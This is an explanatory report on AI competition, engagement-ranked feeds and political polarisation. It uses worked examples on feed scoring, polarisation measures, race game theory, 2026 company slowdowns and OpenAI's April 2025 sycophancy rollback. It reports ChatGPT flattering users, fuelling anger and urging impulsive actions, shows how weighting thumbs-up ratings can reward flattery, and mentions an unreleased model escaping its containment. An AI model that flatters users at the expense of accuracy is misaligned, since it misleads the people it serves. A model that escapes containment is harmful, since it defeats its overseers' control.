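# Competitive AI deployment, political polarisation and the feedback between people and AI systems

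## How competition, AI systems and public opinion are said to affect one another

Competitive AI deployment is the release of artificial intelligence (AI) systems by companies that fear losing customers, investors or technical leadership to their rivals. The products that matter most for politics are ranked feeds and chatbots. A ranked feed orders social media posts by an algorithm's predictions about the user, while a chronological feed puts the newest post first. A chatbot answers questions and holds conversations using a language model, an AI system that has learned to produce text from large amounts of existing text.

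The worry about these products is that competition pushes firms to tune them to please or provoke, that the public grows more divided and more confused as a result, and that the next products then learn from that public. Taken apart, the claim has five links:

1. Rivalry makes firms hurry, because a delay may hand users and investors to a competitor.
2. Firms in a hurry optimise proxy measures. A proxy measure is a quantity that is easy to measure and stands in for what the firm really wants.
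3. The systems learn whatever behaviour scores well on those measures.
4. That behaviour changes what people believe and how they feel about one another.
5. People's changed behaviour becomes training data for the next systems, and also the demand that those systems compete to meet.

Researchers have described parts of this chain in general terms. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, note that the incentives of firms, governments and users can generate races, but also cooperation on safety. Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI coevolution*, describe a feedback loop in which users' choices supply the data that train an algorithm, the algorithm influences their later choices, and those choices go into the next round of training. Any feedback loop, where a process's output becomes part of its next input, amplifies errors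 if each round enlarges them and corrects them if each round shrinks them, so knowing that a loop exists is not enough to predict which will happen.

Any of the links could fail while the others hold. A firm with no rivals might still optimise a proxy if it relied on advertising. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University points out that session length, engagement and return visits represent attention that a platform can sell. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025), an expert report on recommendation algorithms, adds that companies reward product teams for short-term gains in usage. If advertising and internal bonuses explain most of the behaviour, slowing the race would change little. A badly behaved system may also leave its users' opinions unchanged.

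### How companies build and adjust the two products

Large platforms typically produce a ranked feed in four stages, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute. Moderation removes posts that break the rules; a quick, shallow search picks candidates out of what may be billions of items; a ranking model gives each candidate a score; and a last pass reorders the list, for instance to avoid repetition. The score usually rests on predicted engagement, where engagement means measured use of a product, such as clicks, likes, replies, time spent and return visits. In the code that X (2026), formerly Twitter, released for its "For You" feed in May, the formula is

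score = Σ weight × P(action)

Here P(action) is the model's estimate of the probability that the user will take a given action. It covers fifteen actions, including liking the post, replying to it, reposting it and blocking its author. The company sets the weight for each action, and gives negative weights to actions such as blocking and reporting. (*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, one person's reading of what appears to be a later release, counts about sixty predictions.) Engineers adjust the feed by retraining the model on recent user behaviour or changing the weights. They can check the result in an A/B test, in which the company gives randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compares their behaviour.

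Chatbot makers shape the text itself, since there is no list of posts to sort. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, starts with a base model already trained on a large body of text. It fine-tunes the model on examples of ideal responses, some written by people and some by existing models. It then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and receives scores, called reward signals, that make similar answers more or less likely in future. The scores can come from several sources at once, possibly including the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users press, as the news item *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes. For an update, the company tests many small changes to training separately, combines them into one model and evaluates it before launch. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a company statement about a model that had become too flattering, also mentions lighter adjustments,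 including changes to the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives along with the user's words), extra guardrails and wider user testing.

### One invented post, followed through the chain

Suppose a government plans to merge two local hospitals, and an imaginary social media company, Plaza, has been losing users to a competitor for six months. Plaza's managers want better figures before the next earnings report, so they drop a planned year-long study of user satisfaction and tell the feed team to raise the number of replies per user, which a dashboard shows each morning. This number is now a proxy for Plaza's real goal, which is for people to still find the site worth visiting next year. It is an ambiguous proxy, because people reply to things they like and to things they can't stand.

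The team gives a like a weight of 1, a reply a weight of 10 and a block a weight of −20. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports the same ratio between the like and reply weights in X's code. When a user, Dana, opens the app, there are two posts about the merger to score. One explains what the merger would cost. The model estimates a probability of 0.10 that she will like it, 0.01 that she will reply and 0.001 that she will block the author. The other post claims that people who support the merger want pensioners to die, and the model's estimates for it are 0.06, 0.04 and 0.005.

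- Explanation: 0.10 + (10 × 0.01) − (20 × 0.001) = 0.18
- Accusation: 0.06 + (10 × 0.04) − (20 × 0.005) = 0.36

Dana sees the accusation first, although she is less likely to like it and five times as likely to block its author. This can happen even if no one at Plaza wants hostile posts. With a reply weight of 2, the explanation would score 0.10 and the accusation 0.04, so Dana would see the explanation first.

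Dana writes an angry reply. After some weeks of similar posts, she feels colder towards the other party's voters and believes that nearly all of them want hospitals to close, though her own view of the merger has not changed. Plaza retrains its model on data that includes her replies, and the model now predicts that she and users like her will reply more often to accusations. Authors notice what spreads and write more of it. The competitor sees Plaza's usage recover and raises its own reply weight. A chatbot company collects public posts to train its next model, and a larger share of them are accusations than last year.

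A chatbot could play the same part by telling Dana that she is obviously right about the merger and that her opponents are heartless. If she gives the reply a thumbs-up and the company uses such ratings as a reward signal, the next version will produce more replies like it.

The ease of telling this story is not evidence that it happens. Dana might instead scroll past the accusation or block its author. Retraining would then lower the predicted replies or raise the predicted blocks, similar posts would appear lower in her feed, and the same loop would correct the error.

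### Four measures that can move separately

Dana's feelings changed but her opinion did not, so whether she became "more polarised" depends on the definition. According to *Development and Validation of the Affective Polarization Scale*, two-thirds of studies of political polarisation do not define the term. Four quantities need separate names.

Issue polarisation is the distance between groups' positions on policy questions. Affective polarisation is dislike and distrust of people who support the other party. Perceived polarisation is how far apart people believe the groups to be. Mahir, Sharma and colleagues (2026) stress in *Political polarization and mental wellbeing* that this belief may be accurate or exaggerated. Attitude extremity is how far one person's opinion lies from the midpoint of a scale, regardless of what others think.

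Researchers usually measure feelings towards a group with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate the group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). A large gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party counts as high affective polarisation, as Erdogan, Jaworsky and colleagues (2026) explain in *The evolving study of political polarization*. The invented figures below describe a country with two parties and, to keep the sums short, two voters in each. Positions on the hospital merger run from 0 (against) to 10 (in favour).

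| | First survey | Second survey | Third survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions of Party A's voters | 3 and 4 | 3 and 4 | 1 and 6 |
| Positions of Party B's voters | 6 and 7 | 6 and 7 | 4 and 9 |
| Issue polarisation (gap between party averages) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Attitude extremity (average distance from 5) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Average rating of own party | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Average rating of other party | 45 | 20 | 20 |
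| Affective polarisation (difference in ratings) | 30 | 55 | 55 |
| Perceived polarisation (gap that voters guess) | 4 | 7 | 7 |

Affective polarisation nearly doubles between the first and second surveys, although no voter changes their mind about hospitals. Between the second and third, individual voters become more extreme, but the party averages stay 3 points apart because each party now contains one moderate and one hardliner.

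Polarisation scores based on the thermometer can rise without any added dislike of the other side, which matters when studies report small changes. In *Effects of an 8-Week Mindfulness Course on Affective Polarization*, participants rated both sides of Britain's debate over leaving the European Union, and the researchers subtracted the rating of the rival side from the rating of the participant's own side. This is common practice, but in the table, a rise from 75 to 100 in warmth towards one's own party would also have raised the difference from 30 to 55. The choice of whom people rate matters too. *Political engagement and online political hostility among American X/Twitter users* relies on ratings of six politicians, and its authors warn that feelings about party leaders are not the same as feelings about a party's ordinary supporters.

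### What "destabilise" could mean

A society can be polarised and still hold elections, obey its courts and change governments peacefully. Mahir and colleagues use the terms "destructive" and "pernicious" polarisation for the extreme case, in which opposing groups see one another as existential threats, and democratic norms, trust in institutions and social cohesion suffer. Researchers can test the claim that AI products destabilise a country once they specify measurable outcomes, and at least five are reasonable candidates.

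Hostility between groups is the easiest to measure. Besides using feeling thermometers, researchers ask whether people would work with, live near or marry someone from the other party, and they run games in which participants divide money with a stranger whose party they know. Loss of agreed facts differs from disagreement about values. A survey can measure it as the gap between the parties in the share of people who accept a checkable statement, such as that unemployment rose last year.

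Trust in elections and courts can be measured by the share of a losing party's voters who believe that officials counted the votes honestly, or who say they would accept a ruling against their side. These figures need to be compared with how officials and judges actually behaved, since distrust is justified if an election was rigged. Records of attacks and threats measure political violence, while surveys measure how many people approve of it. The two should be reported separately, because most people who say they approve of violence will never attack anyone.

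Whether institutions can still correct errors is the hardest thing to measure. One could time how long a newspaper, an election office or a regulator takes to correct a false report or a faulty product, and count how many people who saw the error also see the correction. The Knight-Georgetown Institute lists difficulty of reversal among the marks of systemic harm, because the damage persists even after a company improves the algorithm that started it. In Plaza's case, the test would be whether Dana's ratings recover once the reply weight comes down.

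A feed that makes people rate the other party two degrees colder has slightly increased hostility. Connecting that increase with violence or a refusal to accept an election result would require further evidence.

### What each kind of study can show

A field experiment changes a real product, or people's use of it, for randomly chosen users. Because assignment is random, any later difference between the groups beyond what chance would produce is the effect of the change. Such experiments give the best evidence on whether a feed or chatbot alters opinions, though each covers one product in one period, often a few weeks. The Knight-Georgetown Institute wants platforms to keep some users out of design changes for twelve months or more, to detect slow effects. Effects can also leak between the groups, which *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) calls difficult to prevent. If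 Dana is in the group with the new feed and her angry reply reaches a neighbour in the other group, both may grow more hostile, and the comparison will understate the total effect. An experiment on a few thousand people also can't show how authors would write if every user's feed changed.

In a survey experiment, researchers show different material, such as two versions of a chatbot's answer, to randomly chosen groups of participants and then ask them questions. This design can isolate the effect of a single feature, such as tone, which is rarely possible in a field experiment. But researchers choose what participants read, and participants often answer only minutes later. Erdogan and colleagues add that many experiments use convenience samples rather than representative ones, and that some respondents exaggerate their disagreement to signal loyalty to their side.

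An audit examines a system's output, for example by running test accounts, putting a fixed list of questions to a chatbot or tracking which posts stay high in a feed. Audits are good at catching false answers and lopsided rankings, but they do not measure what readers go on to believe and reveal little about motive. *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025), an audit of a popular feed on the discussion site Reddit, cautions that its statistics can neither establish nor rule out an intention to promote antisocial posts. Published code does not supply the missing information. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* observes that only the company can answer some of the most interesting questions, and only if it ran the A/B test.

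Researchers can use simulations and mathematical models to study what they can't test in experiments, but the results depend on assumptions. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) uses an artificial version of X and varies only the scoring rule, which no outsider can do on the real site. A simulation can also run a feedback loop for a hundred rounds in an afternoon. However, Pedreschi and colleagues note that its chosen settings may exclude outcomes that nobody foresaw.

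*A Flexible Measure of Voter Polarization* (2025) uses a mathematical model to prove that when opinions spread apart around the boundary between two political groups, affective polarisation must rise, and that the reverse need not hold. The result is certain within the model, but data are needed to check whether voters in a given country behave as the model assumes.

Testing the whole chain would require records, for every round, of what the system recommended, how people reacted, and how the company retrained the system on those reactions. Pedreschi and colleagues call for such data. Existing datasets typically lack the earlier recommendations that influenced a user's choice, and outsiders do not know how often platforms retrain. Most available evidence therefore covers one link at a time, and two studies that seem to contradict each other may have measured different links, over different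 periods, with different definitions of polarisation.

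## The race among AI developers in 2026

Rivalry is supposed to start the chain by making firms hurry, yet during 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies said publicly that they would rather go more slowly. They may not have meant it, but game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, shows how firms can end up moving fast even when they all sincerely prefer a slow pace.

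### Two firms and one prize

Suppose that two developers compete for a prize of 100, and each decides whether to be careful or hasty. At equal pace, each has half the chance of winning. A hasty firm beats a careful one 80% of the time. A careful winner's product is safe with probability 0.95 and a hasty winner's with probability 0.80, and an unsafe product voids the prize. On average, a firm can then expect the following:

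| | Rival is careful | Rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is careful | 0.5 × 0.95 × 100 = 47.5 | 0.2 × 0.95 × 100 = 19 |
| Firm is hasty | 0.8 × 0.80 × 100 = 64 | 0.5 × 0.80 × 100 = 40 |

Hurrying gives a firm a higher payoff in both columns, so both firms hurry and get 40 each, although they would get 47.5 each if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises do not help, because a firm that fully trusted its rival's promise to be careful would still gain 16.5 by hurrying.

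In this version an unsafe product earns nothing but does no damage. If we add damage to the model, each firm loses an amount L when either releases an unsafe product, for instance because the public turns against AI in general. The chance of an unsafe product is 0.05 if both firms are careful, 0.17 if one hurries and 0.20 if both do.

- Against a careful rival, caution yields 47.5 − 0.05L and haste yields 64 − 0.17L. Caution is better once L exceeds 137.5.
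- Against a hasty rival, caution yields 19 − 0.17L and haste yields 40 − 0.20L. Haste is better as long as L is below 700.

For any L between 137.5 and 700, each firm does best by matching the other. At L = 300, two careful firms get 32.5 each and two hasty firms lose 20 each, but neither hasty firm would gain by slowing down alone. A firm that did so would give up most of its chance at the prize and lower the risk only from 0.20 to 0.17, because its rival creates most of the danger.

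In this range, each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. At L = 300, a firm should hurry if it thinks its rival is more than 62% likely to hurry, and at L = 200 the threshold is 33%. Fear that the rival will hurry is enough to make a firm hurry, even if the fear is wrong. A believable assurance that the rival won't hurry could therefore stop the race, which it could not do in the prisoner's dilemma.

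Two changes to the example make caution easier. If only the firm that released the unsafe product bears the loss, caution is the best choice whatever the rival does once L exceeds about 233, compared with 700 when both firms do. If being careful brings a firm staff or customers worth more than 21, rushing no longer gives it an advantage, even when L is zero.

### Many teams, and what they know

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the best-known formal model of an AI race. Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI. With probability s the project succeeds, which is worth 1 to the winner, and with probability 1 − s it ends in a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets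 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity and runs from 0 (it doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster). When µ is large, capability decides the race and teams gain little by cutting corners on safety.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by departing alone. They start with teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. If such a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more to it than losing, so the expected gain is εse/µ. Against this stands the extra risk in the cases that the team would have won anyway, which is ε/n. The two balance when

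s = µ / (en)

and the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en.

When every team knows every capability, the result depends on the leader's margin over the runner-up, Δ. To overtake, the runner-up must accept a safety level lower than the leader's by Δ. This is worthwhile unless the leader has already cut its own safety to Δ/e, so a leader with a narrow margin takes large risks. In the intermediate case, where each team knows only its own capability, a team with capability x sets its safety at x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take larger risks.

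The following probabilities of disaster come from putting µ = 2 into the model's formulas:

| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| All capabilities | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams make the race more dangerous in every row, and less enmity makes it safer or leaves the risk at zero. However, more teams can lower the risk slightly when each knows only its own capability and µ is large, because the best of five teams is rarely a weak one with reason to gamble. With e = 0.5 and µ = 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

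Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that teams are safest when they know nothing about their own or their rivals' progress. A team that learns it is behind, or that a rival is close, is tempted to skimp on safety.

These percentages are not forecasts. The model has one race with one winner, and no customers, regulators or second chances. Real developers release a new AI system every few months and share a market, so they lose less by coming second than they would in the model. They can also talk to one another. The results still give reason to expect that in 2026 firms will tie their caution to their rivals' behaviour, and that unilateral restraint will be rare, and rarer when competition is close.

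### Promises that depend on rivals

The event that best fits these expectations came in February, when Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, changed its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic (2026) describes the policy, which dates from 2023, as a voluntary framework for limiting catastrophic risks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that earlier versions set out levels of capability and the protections required at each, and included a commitment to pause if the protections fell behind. Version 3.0, effective from 24 February, dropped that unconditional promise.

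Anthropic's stated reasons nearly match the right-hand column of the two-firm table. The company argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes that passage along with a remark by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement reported by Firstpost, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors", which remained in July's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

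A company that wanted to drop a burdensome promise would cite competition whether or not it was the real reason, so these statements are weaker evidence of Anthropic's motives than they seem. They do show that Anthropic expected the argument to persuade people. The change may also have made the race worse. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders regard the change as a broken commitment, and that some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless. In the two-firm example, a firm's promise works only by making its rival less afraid that the firm will rush. If promises are no longer credible, each firm has to assume that the others will rush.

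In June, Anthropic offered to slow down if every rival did the same, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post by a developer who uses AI coding tools every day. He dismisses the offer because he thinks some rival would always refuse, so Anthropic would never have to honour it. He is right if the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma, but in the matching range, a company that sincerely wanted to slow down would make the same conditional offer. We can't tell from the offer alone which game the companies are playing.

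On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model, meaning one that advances the state of the art, for research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that on the same day the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, which he wants Congress to impose on all frontier developers. On its own, then, Anthropic would accept only about a fifth of the delay that it would accept alongside its competitors. This gap suggests that its caution depends on what rivals do, though part of the gap may have other causes, since Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment and has said that they may increase.

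Competition between governments adds to the race among companies. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown with the words "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development. Amodei himself says that authoritarian states must not build the most powerful systems first. In the Armstrong model's terms, enmity between the United States and China is high, so an agreement among American companies would leave much of the race in place.

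### Firms that slowed down first

OpenAI twice paused alone, which no company does in the plain prisoner's dilemma. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August, after an unreleased model had escaped the closed environment meant to contain it, the company paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety. In September it paused the training and testing of its most capable models for further safety and security work and shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (Anews, 2026) reports that OpenAI later cited the competitive disadvantage from the September pause as a reason for common standards.

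These pauses count against the claim that competition leaves firms no choice. They are weaker evidence against the wider theory, because OpenAI was responding to trouble with its own systems. A company that expects to bear the damage itself has a reason to stop whatever its rivals do, which is why the threshold for caution in the two-firm example dropped from 700 to 233. A pause by a company with no recent incident of its own would be a better test.

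Anthropic's training delay comes closer to that. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long and expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. He said no safety or security incident had prompted the decision, and the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from capabilities work to safety and security teams, and that more than 100 other employees were due to follow.

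The delay followed an argument that Anthropic had made publicly since September, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that developers slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. "Pacing the Frontier" was already the title of an open letter published in July. His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access to its work, similar to an employee's.
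2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, but the rest required others to act. Amodei warned that some forms of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support.

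Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that he agreed and that his company would also admit such evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right", though Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. According to Alberto, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Altman's promise to match a rival's safety measure is what the two-firm example predicts when L lies in the matching range, and the opposite of what the prisoner's dilemma predicts. The measure was also easy to match, because admitting evaluators doesn't by itself delay a product.

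Amodei calls his theory of why such practices spread a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies take much more interest in that practice. The bonus for careful firms in the two-firm example here takes the form of talent. Amodei admits that the method works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic has to race for the lead in order to set a good example from it, and that its rivals then copy the racing as well as the example. He also considers the safety standard at the "top" far too low to justify the racing. The recruitment account comes from Amodei, who has the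 most reason to believe it, and no one has measured whether the copied precautions outweigh the added speed.

### What the restraint cost

A slowdown that did not set the companies back would be little evidence of the pressure they are under. Amodei argues that six weeks is "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Critics such as Häggström (2026) are unconvinced. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he likens the 14-day rule to driving through fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. In his hypothetical example, six more generations of Claude models are released before the process reaches a critical level of capability, and waiting 14 days each time would add only twelve weeks.

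Tech Trenches raises a more basic difficulty, which is that no outsider saw the original November date and none will see when pretraining begins. Anthropic's prospectus offers some independent support for the delay, which the company had disclosed there on 26 October. Anthropic had to file this document before selling shares to the public, and a false statement in it carries legal risk. The prospectus also warned investors that safety measures could slow the company's progress relative to competitors. However, smaller research projects continued during the delay and made up for part of the lost time.

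Investors did not seem worried either. Anthropic had listed on the stock exchange on 19 November, and its shares rose by about 8% on the morning of the announcement. The rise is poor evidence either way, because the company was joining a set of global share indexes that day, which obliges some funds to buy its shares. It does, however, count against the idea that investors punish any visible caution.

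The releases that stayed on schedule are more telling. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and two more models on 9 November, ten days before the listing. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), but this is a repost of news and commentary and weak evidence. If the dates are right, one competitor kept up its pace while two others held work back. This is consistent with a hasty firm exploiting careful ones, but equally consistent with a company releasing four models because they were ready.

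These released products matter more for the political effects of AI than the delayed training runs do. The pauses of 2026 concerned break-ins, stolen models and systems that might escape human control. A company could take those dangers seriously and still rush to release a chatbot without testing its personality. Competition for everyday users, the subject of OpenAI's internal "Code Orange", may therefore continue undiminished while the same companies discuss limits on superintelligence. Competition also has benefits. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, credits commercial competition with driving progress, giving people choice and helping to prevent a concentration of power.

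### Agreements, and how anyone would check them

On 29 September several AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei writes that it advocates steps similar to his embedded evaluators. How much an agreement without penalties can achieve depends on which game describes the race. In the prisoner's dilemma, each company would hurry even after signing. In the matching range, the accord could work without enforcement if each company believes the others will keep to it.

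OpenAI argued in an essay on 30 November that, without shared standards, a developer that slows down on its own cannot know whether the others are doing the same. In September, *Building standards for the next phase of AI* had already called for common measurements and rules for reporting incidents. The November essay went further and proposed that companies agree on capability thresholds, which a developer could cross only after showing that its safeguards were sufficient. One measure would be perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. But the essay does not explain who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement, as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out. Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's perplexity figures, because the figures come from its internal code.

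The Armstrong model suggests that publishing perplexity figures would make the race more dangerous, because every company would learn how far ahead or behind it is. A company that learned it was two months behind might cut its testing to catch up. The embedded evaluators would instead provide evidence of how careful each company is being. The model doesn't include such evidence, because its teams work out their rivals' safety levels by reasoning alone. In the two-firm example, this evidence would let a frightened firm slow down. A workable agreement may need both kinds of disclosure, since nobody can enforce a capability threshold without measuring capability, but they should not get equal credit for making firms safer. Armstrong and colleagues also note that keeping capabilities secret can get in the way of building trust.

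The first results would do little to reassure a rival developer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in November on its work inside Anthropic. It estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, mostly because of help from AI. In the published version, according to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

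Amodei argues that only a law can secure widespread compliance. He wants government agencies or licensed outside testers to examine frontier models, with the power to stop dangerous ones. A law changes the payoffs directly, so it would work even in a prisoner's dilemma. It would also suit companies that can afford to comply. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that rules designed for firms with large legal teams would let established companies write the terms and shut out newcomers. Those companies could cite the Armstrong model in their defence, because it finds that a race with fewer teams is usually safer. But the model covers only the risk of disaster, and leaves out the high prices, poor products and political influence that could come with a market of two or three companies.

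### The companies that buy AI

Companies that buy AI face a similar choice. A company may deploy AI because it expects to save money or because it fears that a competitor will deploy it first, and the purchase alone doesn't show which. If deployment grew but measured benefits did not, the cause might be fear, or companies might be buying early and taking years to reorganise their work, as with any new technology. Survey researchers can distinguish these explanations only if they ask managers why they bought AI as well as what they gained.

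Some customers resist the pressure to keep up. The developer who writes Tech Trenches went back from Claude Opus 4.6 to version 4.5 when the newer model stopped following his instructions, and for most of that year he avoided whichever model was newest. His habits are not evidence of how large companies behave, since their managers have to explain to their boards why a competitor has something they lack. But buyers like him could influence the race among developers. In the two-firm example, firms benefit from hurrying because the first product takes the whole prize of 100. Being first is worth less when customers wait to see whether a product works.

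## The ChatGPT update of April 2025

In the last week of April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users so much that the company withdrew it within days. Researchers call this fault sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

There are two detailed public accounts of the update, which is unusual for a product decision at an AI company. OpenAI published one within about a week. The other, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), is a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The accounts agree on most of the events but differ on how clearly OpenAI's staff had warned against the release.

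### OpenAI's account

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a routine update to GPT-4o, the language model behind ChatGPT at the time. The update combined several changes, intended partly to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and fresher data. Before launch, OpenAI ran automated tests on fixed sets of questions, safety tests focused mainly on harm from malicious users, and an A/B test with a small number of users. Experienced staff also talked to the model, a step the company calls a "vibe check".

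The automated tests looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some of the expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. No release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had been discussing the risk for a while. As Fortune pointed out, flattery was already against the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. Managers chose to rely on the good test results over the impressions of a few testers, a decision OpenAI later described as "the wrong call".

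The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night engineers changed the system prompt. The Algorithmic Bridge reported that the text they removed included an instruction to adapt to the user's tone and preference. On Monday 28 April the engineers began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

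OpenAI acknowledged faults in the withdrawn model beyond flattery, including "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions." Fueling anger is the most obviously relevant to politics, but neither OpenAI nor the newspaper reports any measurement of users' opinions or of their feelings about other people. The episode therefore provides evidence about how a company comes to release such a system, but little about the system's effect on the public.

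### What employees added

Engineers had built many candidate versions of GPT-4o and A/B tested the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. Staff called the winner HH. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's replies and were more likely to return to it daily. In its post, OpenAI mentioned only that users seemed to like the model, though it listed "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests measure.

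Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that in early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used the chatbot, a move that was controversial inside the company. By April 2025, the newspaper reports, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important yardstick. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said the company pays attention to return visits because they show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". Users may return for that reason, but they may also return because the chatbot praised them, so the return rate is as ambiguous a proxy as the number of replies in a social media feed.

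Employees describe the testers' warning as more specific than OpenAI does. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said that the team had found HH too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user. Three employees said that the team opened a channel on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The managers' decision is harder to excuse if the employees are right, because it overrode a correct diagnosis rather than a vague unease. Both sides had reasons to favour their own account, and the Slack messages that could show which is right are not public.

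OpenAI told users that the rollback restored a version with "more balanced" behaviour, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify that version as GG, which dated from late March and was also sycophantic. Their claim rests partly on anonymous sources, but Sam Altman also wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. According to the newspaper, OpenAI went back no further than GG because it did not want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default only in August, more than three months after the rollback.

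### How a flattering reply wins

OpenAI traces the fault to how it combined its reward signals. The company assigns weights to signals for criteria such as whether a reply is correct, helpful, safe and popular with users. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

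An example with invented numbers shows how. Suppose a user asks for comments on a weak business plan. An accurate reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on thumbs-up, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs-up has weight w and the primary signal has the remaining 1 − w, the totals are:

- Accurate: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w
- Flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

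The flattering reply wins when 0.6w is greater than 0.2, which happens once thumbs-up carries more than a third of the weight.

| Weight of thumbs-up | Accurate reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 0.36 | 0.692 | 0.708 |
| 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Raising the weight from 0.30 to 0.36 changes each total by less than 0.02, but it reverses the ranking. Training then makes flattery more likely, instead of accuracy, for every similar prompt.

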